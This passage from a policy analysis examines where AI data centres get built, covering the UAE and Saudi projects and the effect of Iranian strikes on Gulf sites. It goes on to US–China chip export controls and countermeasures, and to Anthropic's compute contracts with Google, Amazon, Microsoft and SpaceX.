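Hosts therefore compete more on speed than on cheap energy, at least against a slow country such as Germany. Speed explains less of the UAE's advantage over the United States. The model values the Emirati site 3.5% above the American one, a difference of about $350 million, and a two-month head start is worth only about a quarter of that. Lower taxes and other costs presumably account for much of the rest. The model calculates in whole years, which can distort the effect of short delays.

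The times are educated guesses. For the United States, Phillips-Robins and colleagues used 20 projects from Epoch AI's data. Projects with on-site power took an average of 13 months, and those on the grid took 25. The researchers raised these figures to 18 and 30 months, partly because queues have grown and partly because Epoch AI may have picked unusually fast projects. They then used the midpoint, 24 months. Without the adjustment, the American figure would be 19 months, three months shorter than the UAE's. The researchers had less data for other countries and have only moderate-to-low confidence in those figures. Their estimate for India's grid, for example, relies heavily on two projects by one company.

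The model also assumes that a data centre earns the same revenue everywhere. Phillips-Robins and colleagues checked this against cloud prices for an older generation of Nvidia chips and found that prices in most countries were within 10% of each other, but South Korea's were 23% higher. In their model, 5% more revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5%. If that relationship held for larger changes, South Korea's higher prices would add 39% to a site's value, several times what it loses through delay. The prices cover only inference, but they may explain why a company might build in a country with long delays if customers there pay well.

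### The UAE's campus

The UAE is the best test of what a fast host can gain. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the U.S. and UAE governments announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as the largest such project outside the United States. The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that will cost about $30 billion.

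The Emirati company G42 leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42 (2025) describes Stargate UAE as a cluster it is building for OpenAI, with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank as partners. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as the user. The host therefore has a much larger stake than a country that only leases land to an American cloud company.

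In return for access to American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. Washington then released the chips in stages. In November 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that G42 could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The approval depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department said it would monitor (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*).

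The approved chips were not enough to fill even the first two buildings. Epoch AI expects those buildings to hold 253,000 H100-equivalents, or about 100,000 chips at 2.5 H100-equivalents each. The approval would cover about a third of those chips, or about 70% if the department counted each pair of processors as one GB300.

In July 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the UAE into a group of countries with much easier export rules. Its announcement cited the UAE's support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, among the reasons. Separate conditions still apply to advanced chips (Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*), although some news reports described them as licence-free for the whole country. Only approved organisations can receive the chips on the easier terms (Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export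 Control Status* (2026)). Other companies in the UAE, including subsidiaries of American ones, can apply to join the approved list (Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026)). Washington thus gave up some control over individual shipments but still decides who may buy.

By early December 2026 the UAE–US AI campus had finished buildings but apparently no running AI capacity. Epoch AI put its computing power at zero on 18 November. Since then, G42's subsidiary Khazna has completed two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and begun testing their systems, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reports that Khazna will soon deliver another 100 megawatts in Ajman, though Epoch AI notes that this site is over a year late.

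Twenty-two months from the announcement would be March 2027, so Stargate UAE could still match or beat Carnegie's estimate. But the first 200 megawatts are only 4% of the planned campus. Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE to reach its full gigawatt in January 2028. Its latest high-resolution satellite image of the site is from November 2025.

The rest of the campus would also strain the UAE's electricity supply. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). An energy-rich host may have plenty of gas and sunlight but still need years to build the power stations.

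### Saudi Arabia's Humain

Saudi Arabia has similar ambitions but has achieved less. Its AI company, Humain, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund backs, plans more than six gigawatts of computing capacity. In September 2026 Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors and said that the war had not delayed its plans, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

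Humain's approved purchases are far smaller than its plans. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*, reports that the company announced plans for 600,000 Nvidia chips on the same day in November 2025 that Washington approved 35,000, about 6% as many. Elon Musk also announced a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain that month. In October 2026, Humain and Nvidia agreed on a more modest programme of about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts, with larger deployments to follow from mid-2027. Even the full 84 megawatts would give Humain little more than 1% of the capacity it wants.

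### What the war did

The Gulf states had long presented themselves as a safe place to invest. In March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and another drone landed near one in Bahrain and damaged it (Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026)). Drone activity disrupted Amazon's services in Bahrain again later that month (Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026)). In September, Amazon still had not fully restored its cloud services in the region.

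Cloud companies normally protect customers by keeping copies of their data and software in several data centres within a region. If each of two sites has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, and the failures are independent, both will fail on only one day in 10,000. In an air campaign the failures are not independent, because the same attacks can damage both sites. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that the usual safeguards failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once, and that this affected customers far outside the Gulf.

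Iran also threatened sites that it had not hit. In March its Revolutionary Guards declared that organisations in the Middle East linked to 18 American technology companies were legitimate targets, according to 财联社's *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026). In April Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in a video that showed a map of its supposed location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war.

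Phillips-Robins and colleagues left the war out of their main results and modelled it separately. In a short war, construction takes six months longer, building costs, excluding computing equipment, rise by 10%, and war insurance costs 0.5% of the initial investment each year. The UAE falls from 3.5% ahead of the United States to 1.7% behind. In a long war, the delay is a year, building costs rise by 20%, and insurance costs 1%. The UAE drops to sixth place, 7.8% behind.

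These scenarios may understate the cost of insurance. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for every $100 million insured. Epoch AI's figures put the cost of 100 megawatts at Stargate UAE at about $3.8 billion. If the $5 million buys a year's cover, insuring those 100 megawatts in full would cost $190 million a year, compared with $38 million in the long-war scenario. Three years at that price would cost more than opening a year late. Insurers have also reduced the amount they will cover, so an owner may have to bear much of the risk itself.

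The war does not seem to have delayed the first two buildings much so far, since Khazna finished them close to the date Epoch AI had expected. It has had a bigger effect on plans for the rest of the campus. In September, Reuters reported that the UAE would probably replace the single campus with a network of sites around the country. Officials were considering underground buildings, sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, and air defences. G42 said work was going to plan.

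Several smaller sites are harder to destroy than one large campus, and developers can now train a model across more than one location. But each site needs its own power connection, and digging into a mountain takes time. The UAE may have to build more slowly to persuade customers that their chips will be safe.

### What a host can and cannot do

A host has authority over a data centre on its territory. It can tax the operator, inspect the building, delay permits for the next phase, and require the operator to keep data in the country or reserve some capacity for local users. In an emergency it can cut off the power or send in soldiers.

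Competition from other sites limits what a host can demand before construction. If a site in the UAE is worth $350 million more to a company than one in the United States, the UAE can extract at most about that much before the company prefers to build in America. After construction, the host's position normally strengthens because the investor can't easily move what it has built, a shift known as the obsolescing bargain. At Stargate UAE, however, the Emirati side will probably own the chips as well as the buildings. If the arrangement broke down, OpenAI could lose computing power it was counting on, but G42 would be left with billions of dollars' worth of hardware and no main tenant.

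Switching off the site would not give the UAE much power over OpenAI either, at least at first. Outside forecasts put OpenAI's total capacity at five to six gigawatts by the end of 2026, so the site's first 200 megawatts would be about 4% of it. Losing a full gigawatt would hurt more, especially if OpenAI had no spare machines for customers in the region.

The host still depends on Washington for new chips and on the developer for updates to a closed model. If world computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year and a host received no new chips for two years, that host's share of the total would fall to 15% of its earlier level. Open-weight models could replace closed ones, but they would run on the same ageing hardware.

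Sam Winter-Levy, who helped build the Carnegie model, still thinks the Gulf states have some leverage. In Arab News' *Oil to algorithms*, he points out that they could freeze payments, turn back to Chinese suppliers or try to seize the chips. Freezing payments is probably the most useful threat because the UAE has promised to invest in American data centres and could withhold the money gradually. China has too few advanced chips to replace Nvidia's, and a seizure would work only once.

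### Could hosts form an OPEC?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that a country or bloc with a meaningful share of the world's AI infrastructure could gain something like the power of OPEC, the group of oil exporters that agree on how much to produce. They think even a single-digit share would be enough to cause real harm if its holder could credibly take it offline.

The attacks on Amazon's data centres support the narrower claim. Damage to three facilities caused months of disruption, and AI services would be similarly vulnerable because computing power cannot be stored. A host that switched off its data centres without warning could cause comparable disruption.

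OPEC's power, however, comes from making money while it withholds oil. Suppose a group of exporters supplies 30 of every 100 barrels of the world's oil and cuts that to 25. If the 5% shortage raises the price by 25%, the group earns slightly more than before, since 25 × 1.25 is 31.25, compared with 30. A country with 2% of the world's compute could not create such a shortage even by shutting everything down, and it would then have nothing to sell at the higher price. Most of the extra profit would go to American companies, which own most of the remaining chips.

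Unlike oil left in the ground, idle chips lose value as they become obsolete. At the initial revenue in the Carnegie model, a one-gigawatt site loses nearly $2 billion each month it is idle.

The shortage would not last long either. If 5% of the world's compute disappeared while the total grew 2.6-fold a year, new chips would restore the old total in about 20 days:

ln(1 ÷ 0.95) ÷ ln 2.6 = 0.054 years

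Customers would still suffer, because companies had already planned to use those new chips for something else. But data centres can go almost anywhere with power, while an oil importer that loses a major supplier may wait years for new fields, which may turn out to be in another OPEC country.

The Gulf's share will also stay small for some time. If world capacity grows 2.6-fold in both 2026 and 2027, the full Stargate UAE cluster will have about 1.5% of the total in January 2028. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that AI data centres will use more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. Using 100 gigawatts continuously for a year takes 876 terawatt-hours, more than the roughly 800 that all the Gulf countries generated in 2023. The United States is the only host with a share large enough to resemble OPEC's. It has 72% of the world's AI compute and also controls most exports of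 the chips.

### American states and towns

States and towns grant many of the permits for those American data centres, so Washington does not decide alone where they go. Residents increasingly want their states and towns to refuse. A Gallup poll found that 70% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, according to *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, published by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states. In polls by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, local opposition rose from 49% to 61% in about four months, reaching nearly 70% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

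Legislators have proposed bills to block new data centres in Virginia, which already has many, and in Georgia and Oklahoma, which developers had liked for their light regulation. Many cities and counties have considered similar measures, and some members of Congress want a national moratorium. Phillips-Robins and colleagues doubt that the broadest proposals will pass, but even a failed campaign can delay a project through hearings and lawsuits.

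A single state has limited bargaining power at the start because a developer can build in another state, so many states offer tax breaks instead of demanding payment. Once construction has begun, a state could withdraw a tax break worth $338 million and the company would still do better to stay if moving would delay it by more than about seven months. At the usual American pace, a new site would take two years.

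A town's refusal therefore matters most when many others refuse too. One cancelled project may move to the next county, and some proposed projects were never serious. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two-thirds of data-centre requests for power disappear when developers have to pay for them. But if local opposition added a year to the typical American project, the United States would fall behind four other countries in the Carnegie ranking.

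Federal policy may also cause delays. Imports met 71% of American demand for large power transformers in 2023, and AGSI warns that new White House restrictions on foreign grid equipment could worsen the shortage. The UAE and Saudi Arabia hope to win some of the projects that American communities turn away, though they would still need US government approval for the chips.

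## The record of export controls and counter-controls

The Gulf states need US approval for their chips because of rules that US officials wrote mainly with China in mind. Since October 2022 the United States has used its position in the supply chain to limit China's computing power, and China has responded with its own controls. No other chokepoint in AI hardware has been tested for as long, but the evidence is messy because both governments kept changing the rules and companies kept finding ways around them.

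### What Washington restricted

The October 2022 controls required a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. Nvidia responded with slower chips that stayed within the limits. One of these, the H20, had about 15% of the H100's peak 8-bit speed, though its fast memory made it useful for inference.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) as having expanded the controls since then "in fits and starts". In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have divided the world into tiers with different licensing terms for AI chips and controlled some model weights. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the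 rule. BIS did not formally rescind most of it until November 2026, so for 18 months companies were unsure which parts still applied.

Policy on individual chips changed even faster. In April 2025 the US government stopped sales of the H20 to China by requiring a licence, and in July it agreed to let them resume. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's peak speed. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the government was still approving H200 sales case by case a year later.

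The rule of November 2026 deals with chips that never enter China. It requires a licence for advanced chips if the seller knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score on this measure is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s:

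12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) = 758

The 2,000 or so chips that ByteDance rents in Norway are about six times over this limit. Chinese companies could try to spread their rentals over many small sites, but they would need more than 1,300 sites to rent a million H100-equivalents. The rule also counts data centres as one if they are networked to share work, so it would cover most attempts at distributed training.

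Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Washington can't easily take back chips it has already let a foreign company buy, so it threatens to withhold future ones. That should worry a cloud company that plans to expand more than one that only wants to keep running its existing machines.

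The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which officials consider likely smuggling routes. Customers with American headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. This makes it easier for an American hyperscaler to equip a data centre in Malaysia than for a Malaysian company, so a measure against China also helps American platforms abroad.

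### How China replied

China's strongest reply has been to control materials. In April 2025 it began requiring case-by-case licences for exports of seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers need for high-performance magnets. In October it announced that it would extend the controls to five more rare earths, some processing technology and some battery materials, and for the first time to goods that foreign companies make with Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that the United States has long claimed this kind of authority over semiconductors.

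Beijing suspended the October controls for a year after trade talks with Washington. On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension ended, it extended it by only two months. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) describes the extension as preserving part of the deal that followed a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. China later extended a separate suspension, covering exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, until 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). Both suspensions run out before the February deadline for foreign data centres, so Beijing can see how strictly Washington applies its new rule before deciding whether to renew them. The April 2025 licences remain in force.

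China's rare-earth threat seems to have made Washington more restrained. As part of the 2025 truce, Washington paused a rule that would have extended its trade blacklist to companies majority-owned by those already on it. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that, a year later, members of Congress were criticising the administration for refusing to add dozens of other Chinese companies to the list. Fear of retaliation may explain the refusal, but so may Trump's wish for more trade. The threat did not end the chip controls or prevent the November rule.

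Beijing has also discouraged its own companies from buying Nvidia's chips. In August 2025, soon after Washington allowed H20 sales to resume, Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the chip. The next month they told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for China. This deprives Chinese developers of useful hardware in the short term, but it guarantees customers for Huawei. An American licence is worth little to Nvidia unless Beijing also wants the sale. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that the Trump administration approved very large chip sales to Chinese companies, but Nvidia's latest forecast included none.

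On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and agents built for defence or critical infrastructure. Chan's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026) reports that Beijing could restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities. The list also includes designs for some AI and memory chips.

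The draft's exemptions are broad. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces, and technology already public through open-source releases or papers would stay outside the controls. Open-source exports and Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad would get simpler licensing (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)). Companies had to start registering certain transfers immediately, while the ministry collected comments on the draft until 15 November.

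The draft evidently did not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks later, although the model's 3 trillion parameters put it well above the proposed size limit. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry calls the revision routine and not directed at any country. For now, the draft gives Beijing an option to restrict model exports more than a means of putting pressure on other countries. A strict ban would hurt foreign companies that expect updates to Chinese models. It would also hurt China much more than a ban on rare-earth exports does, because it would drive those companies to American suppliers and Chinese developers would lose the foreign users they have worked to attract.

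### The parts played by Taiwan and the Netherlands

For the controls to work, the United States has to reach companies outside its territory. Its main legal tool is the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology or software. Almost every advanced chip is covered, because factories everywhere use American machines and design programs. The November 2026 rule cancelled most of the diffusion rule but kept the foreign direct product rule's worldwide reach for AI chips.

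The controls prevent TSMC in Taiwan from making Huawei's AI chips and require it to help with enforcement. Because a Chinese company might order chips through a designer that appears unconnected to it, American rules require factories to presume that certain advanced chips are meant for data centres and need a licence, unless they can show otherwise. The November rule narrows how factories and packaging companies can overcome this presumption when the designer is not on an approved list, depending on where the designer or its parent is based.

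TSMC is a natural place for such checks because it sees each design and knows who placed the order. It also has a strong reason to be careful, since it depends on American machines, software and customers. But the arrangement works only while TSMC and Taiwan's government cooperate. American inspectors could not easily do the same job from outside the factory.

The Dutch government has never allowed ASML, which makes lithography machines, to deliver an EUV machine to China, so Chinese factories have to make their best chips with older lithography machines. The factories can still print fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes longer and produces more defects. China still has access to some of these older machines, and American lawmakers want to reduce that access.

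The proposed MATCH Act would push allies to restrict sales and maintenance of advanced chip-making equipment destined for China. Existing factories can keep running without new machines, but they would eventually struggle without spare parts and trained engineers. In *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, says lawmakers softened the act before adding it to the annual defence bill. The softened version would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several important tools that China can buy today.

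The Dutch government can refuse to tighten its own rules, but ASML can't easily do without the light sources it makes in the United States. Washington could therefore probably force the Netherlands to accept a ban, but this would cause a dispute with a country whose cooperation it needs in the long run. ASML would lose Chinese sales, while most of the intended security benefit would go to the United States. In July 2026, Beijing denounced the American measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

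### What happened to chips and sales

By April 2026 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of new AI computing power in China. Epoch AI attributes this to the pause in Nvidia's official exports after Washington tightened the rules on the H20. The comparison uses rated speeds, so it may overstate Huawei's contribution if its chips perform worse in practice.

Huawei's rise to first place is weak evidence that China has more computing power. For example, if Nvidia's annual sales to China fell from 700,000 H100-equivalents to 100,000 while Huawei's rose from 300,000 to 400,000, Huawei's share would jump from 30% to 80%, but China would get half as much new computing power. The real figures may be less extreme, but China's share of the world's AI compute did fall while Huawei was taking the lead.

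Chinese companies made up part of the shortage with smuggled chips and a large amount of computing power rented abroad. Smuggled chips may add well over half to what the companies officially own, though estimates vary widely. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) quotes Congressman Michael Lawler as saying that controls on physical exports let China "access our tech through the cloud". Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies rushed to rent more Nvidia-powered capacity abroad in November because they expected tighter rules. Some recent demand for foreign data centres may therefore be stockpiling that would fade once the rule took full effect.

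The cost to American companies depends on which chips the government blocks. Nvidia had made the H20 for China and could not easily sell it elsewhere, so it took a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 stock and supply commitments in the quarter to April 2025, and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales in the following quarter. If the government blocks chips that are also in demand elsewhere, Nvidia can sell most of them to other customers during a shortage. Even a loss of $8 billion in sales would be about 7% of its data-centre revenue for the quarter to October 2026.

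The loss could grow if the shortage ends. Nvidia would then want its Chinese customers back, but they might already have moved their software from CUDA to Huawei's tools. American makers of chip-making machines face a similar risk, because a Chinese factory that replaces an American machine with a local one gives the local supplier experience as well as money.

### Do the controls hold China back or speed it up?

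Supporters of the controls can point out that the United States has roughly eight times as much AI compute as China, and that Huawei cannot make enough chips to close the gap. Reuters credits the controls with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, but adds that Chinese rivals are finding workarounds.

Critics reply that the controls protect Huawei's home market much as tariffs would. Chinese developers that once preferred Nvidia now have to help Huawei improve its software, and Beijing has a reason to finance the whole supply chain. Huawei's lead over Nvidia in China supports this view. Beijing's pressure on companies to turn down Nvidia's chips also supports it, since a government that expected to depend on Nvidia for decades would probably not do this. The draft export list includes chip designs, which suggests that Beijing thinks it has technology worth protecting. This is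 weaker evidence, because governments often protect technology that other countries don't want.

Both sides could be right about different periods. Suppose that without controls China would import 100 units of computing power a year and make 20 itself, with its own output growing 30% a year. Under controls, it imports only 30 units, but its output grows 60% a year because Huawei has more customers and money.

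| Year | Supply without controls | Total so far | Supply with controls | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 134 | 380 | 81 | 193 |
| 5 | 157 | 681 | 161 | 466 |
| 7 | 197 | 1,052 | 366 | 1,071 |

In these invented figures, the controls reduce China's supply for four years. From the fifth year, China gets more each year than it would have without them, and by the seventh it has received more in total. Someone who thinks the next three or four years will settle who leads in AI would want the controls, but someone who expects the contest to last several decades might not.

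A ban on chip sales raises demand for Huawei's products, whereas a ban on chip-making tools limits how many Huawei can supply. If the tool ban held China's output growth at 30% in this example, China would stay 70 units a year worse off and never catch up. The critics' argument is therefore much stronger against controls on chips alone than against controls on chips and tools together. This also means the Netherlands may have more influence over China's long-term position than Nvidia does.

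The available data cannot settle the argument because nobody can observe a China without controls. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the first rules, so demand for AI chips took off at almost the same time as the restrictions. China's government had also decided to rely less on foreign chips years earlier, after the United States cut off ZTE, and would have supported Huawei anyway. Since August 2025, Beijing's own pressure on buyers has reduced Nvidia's sales, so not all of the fall can be due to American policy.

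Comparing China before and after a rule doesn't isolate the rule's effect. Chinese companies bought chips and chipmaking machines early when they expected new restrictions, which raised purchases before a rule and lowered them afterwards. Factories take years to build, so Huawei's output in 2026 partly reflects decisions from before the H20 halt. No other country makes a good comparison either. India faces fewer restrictions, but it has no equivalent of Huawei and far fewer frontier developers.

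Small benchmark gaps are also ambiguous evidence about the effect of controls. A supporter can argue that Chinese models would be level or ahead if their developers had more chips, and a critic that scarcity taught those developers to train efficiently. Moonshot's low training costs are consistent with both arguments.

### Nvidia's influence and the bills in Congress

Nvidia has argued throughout that it should be allowed to compete in China. Its founder, Jensen Huang, warned that if Chinese developers could not buy American chips, they would build on Huawei's, and that Huawei would then sell the same systems to the rest of the world. The argument deserves some weight, because Nvidia has gained a great deal from programmers learning its CUDA software, but the company also has a financial interest in selling chips to China.

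Several decisions went Nvidia's way. The company attacked the diffusion rule when it appeared, and the new administration dropped it. Huang met Trump shortly before the H20's return in July 2025, and the decision on the H200 followed five months later. Given this sequence, Nvidia's lobbying probably mattered, but it was not the only influence. Other companies and several allies had also opposed the diffusion rule, and Mollman (2026) notes in *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* that Trump has pushed for American technology companies generally to get more access to the Chinese market.

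Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026, while US authorities were examining whether restricted chips had reached China through Megaspeed, a Singapore-based partner of Nvidia. Huamani and Madhani (2026) report in *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after Trump intervention* that the board first rejected his offer to return, then reinstated him on 23 November, apparently at Trump's request. Trump joined a board meeting by telephone to argue for him, Mollman reports, and the company said it had relied on advice from senior officials. Trump's intervention came after Nvidia had long tried to influence the government.

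The resignation added momentum to bills that already had support. In July, lawmakers were working to add three chip measures to the annual defence bill, and the House passed its version on 22 July (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). On the day Huang stepped down, House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was "a developing consensus in Congress" on limiting China's access to advanced chips. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer also called for the bills to pass, according to Hancock.

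Lawmakers were pressing for at least four bills. Besides the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more power over exports of advanced chips, and the Chip Security Act would require companies to track where the chips are. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. The administration issued its own remote-access rule four days after Huang resigned. The Commerce Department's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it, which is unusual for a Commerce rule. The announcement came days after Reuters reported that White House officials were discussing whether to remove the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

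Huang's return did not stop the bills. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reports that he was due before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. The same day, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, became the last lawmaker to approve adding three of the bills to the defence package. Congress has passed that package every year for more than half a century, so a president who dislikes one part of it usually has to bargain.

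The text that lawmakers released on 8 December would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for 18 months. It would also make companies track their chips and oblige the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access. The licence requirement would make the November rule harder to abandon than the diffusion rule, which the administration dropped without asking Congress. But sales of the older H200 could continue case by case, and a Chinese company needs only about two and a half H200s to match the peak speed of one Blackwell B200.

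The House could vote within days of the text's release. If the measures failed, they would probably return, because Democrats take control of both houses in January and are already investigating Nvidia's sales to China and the licences for those sales (MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation*).

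## Contracts and refusals of service among clouds, AI developers and their customers

Export controls determine which companies can buy advanced chips, but Anthropic and OpenAI own very few of those chips. They get nearly all their computing power through contracts, often with companies that sell rival models. The terms of those contracts show how quickly each side could leave and what it would lose.

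### What Anthropic owes its suppliers

Anthropic had to disclose its main supply contracts when it applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026. In an amended filing on 2 November, it put its future commitments, mostly for computing, at $895.4 billion. Another amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion, about half of it for the years through 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

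The table's terms for the three hyperscalers come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and its terms for SpaceX come from *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

| Supplier | Anthropic's spending | Period | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract; Anthropic pays any shortfall |
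| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | If Microsoft breaches the contract, or for capacity it has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | Either side, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

The minimum payments make it very expensive for Anthropic to switch cloud providers. The minimum it owes Google averages about $16.5 billion a year. If Anthropic moved to a competitor that offered the same computing for $10 billion a year, it would still owe Google the minimum, so it would pay less by staying. The competitor could win only the work that Anthropic needs beyond the minimum.

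Anthropic's own customers have made few such commitments. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. As of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, just over 1% of what Anthropic now owes its suppliers.

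Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion of its commitments in the year to September 2027. Its revenue over the same year would be about $68 billion at the third-quarter rate. Its $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments would cover nearly two years of such payments, so it can afford a bad year. But it needs its customers to keep increasing their spending, and any of them could move to OpenAI or Google.

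### A landlord that can leave in 90 days

Anthropic first rented computing power from SpaceX in May 2026, agreeing to pay $1.25 billion a month, or up to $15 billion a year, for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI notes that this was more than Anthropic had spent on computing in all of 2025, and that the price may include a large premium. SpaceX had machines to spare partly because it struggled to use them. Slow connections and mismatched chips made it hard to link Colossus 1 to the company's other data centres, according to a Bloomberg report described in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

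By October the two companies had enlarged the deal to about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, more than Anthropic's average minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined. Anthropic could therefore soon be paying the most to the supplier that can leave most easily.

SpaceX or Anthropic can give 90 days' notice to end one agreement after January 2027 and the other after March. Elon Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term. This kind of clause helps whichever side is stronger at the time. If rents rose by 30%, SpaceX could give notice and charge a new tenant $930 million a month more. If rents fell by 30%, Anthropic could threaten to leave unless SpaceX cut the price by the same amount.

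For now the shortage of chips favours SpaceX. It told US regulators that other customers would easily take up the capacity if Anthropic left. SpaceX had a reason to play down its dependence on Anthropic, since it wanted to avoid publishing the contracts, but demand does seem strong. Even Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month for computing power and, according to Musk, wants more (Kowalski 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*).

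SpaceX would still lose a lot of income while it found a new tenant. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter. By November, Anthropic and Google together accounted for more than half of SpaceX's revenue, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*. SpaceX now gives up rent from competitors when it keeps chips for its own Grok models, and Musk has warned that renting out computing power might pay better than developing new AI.

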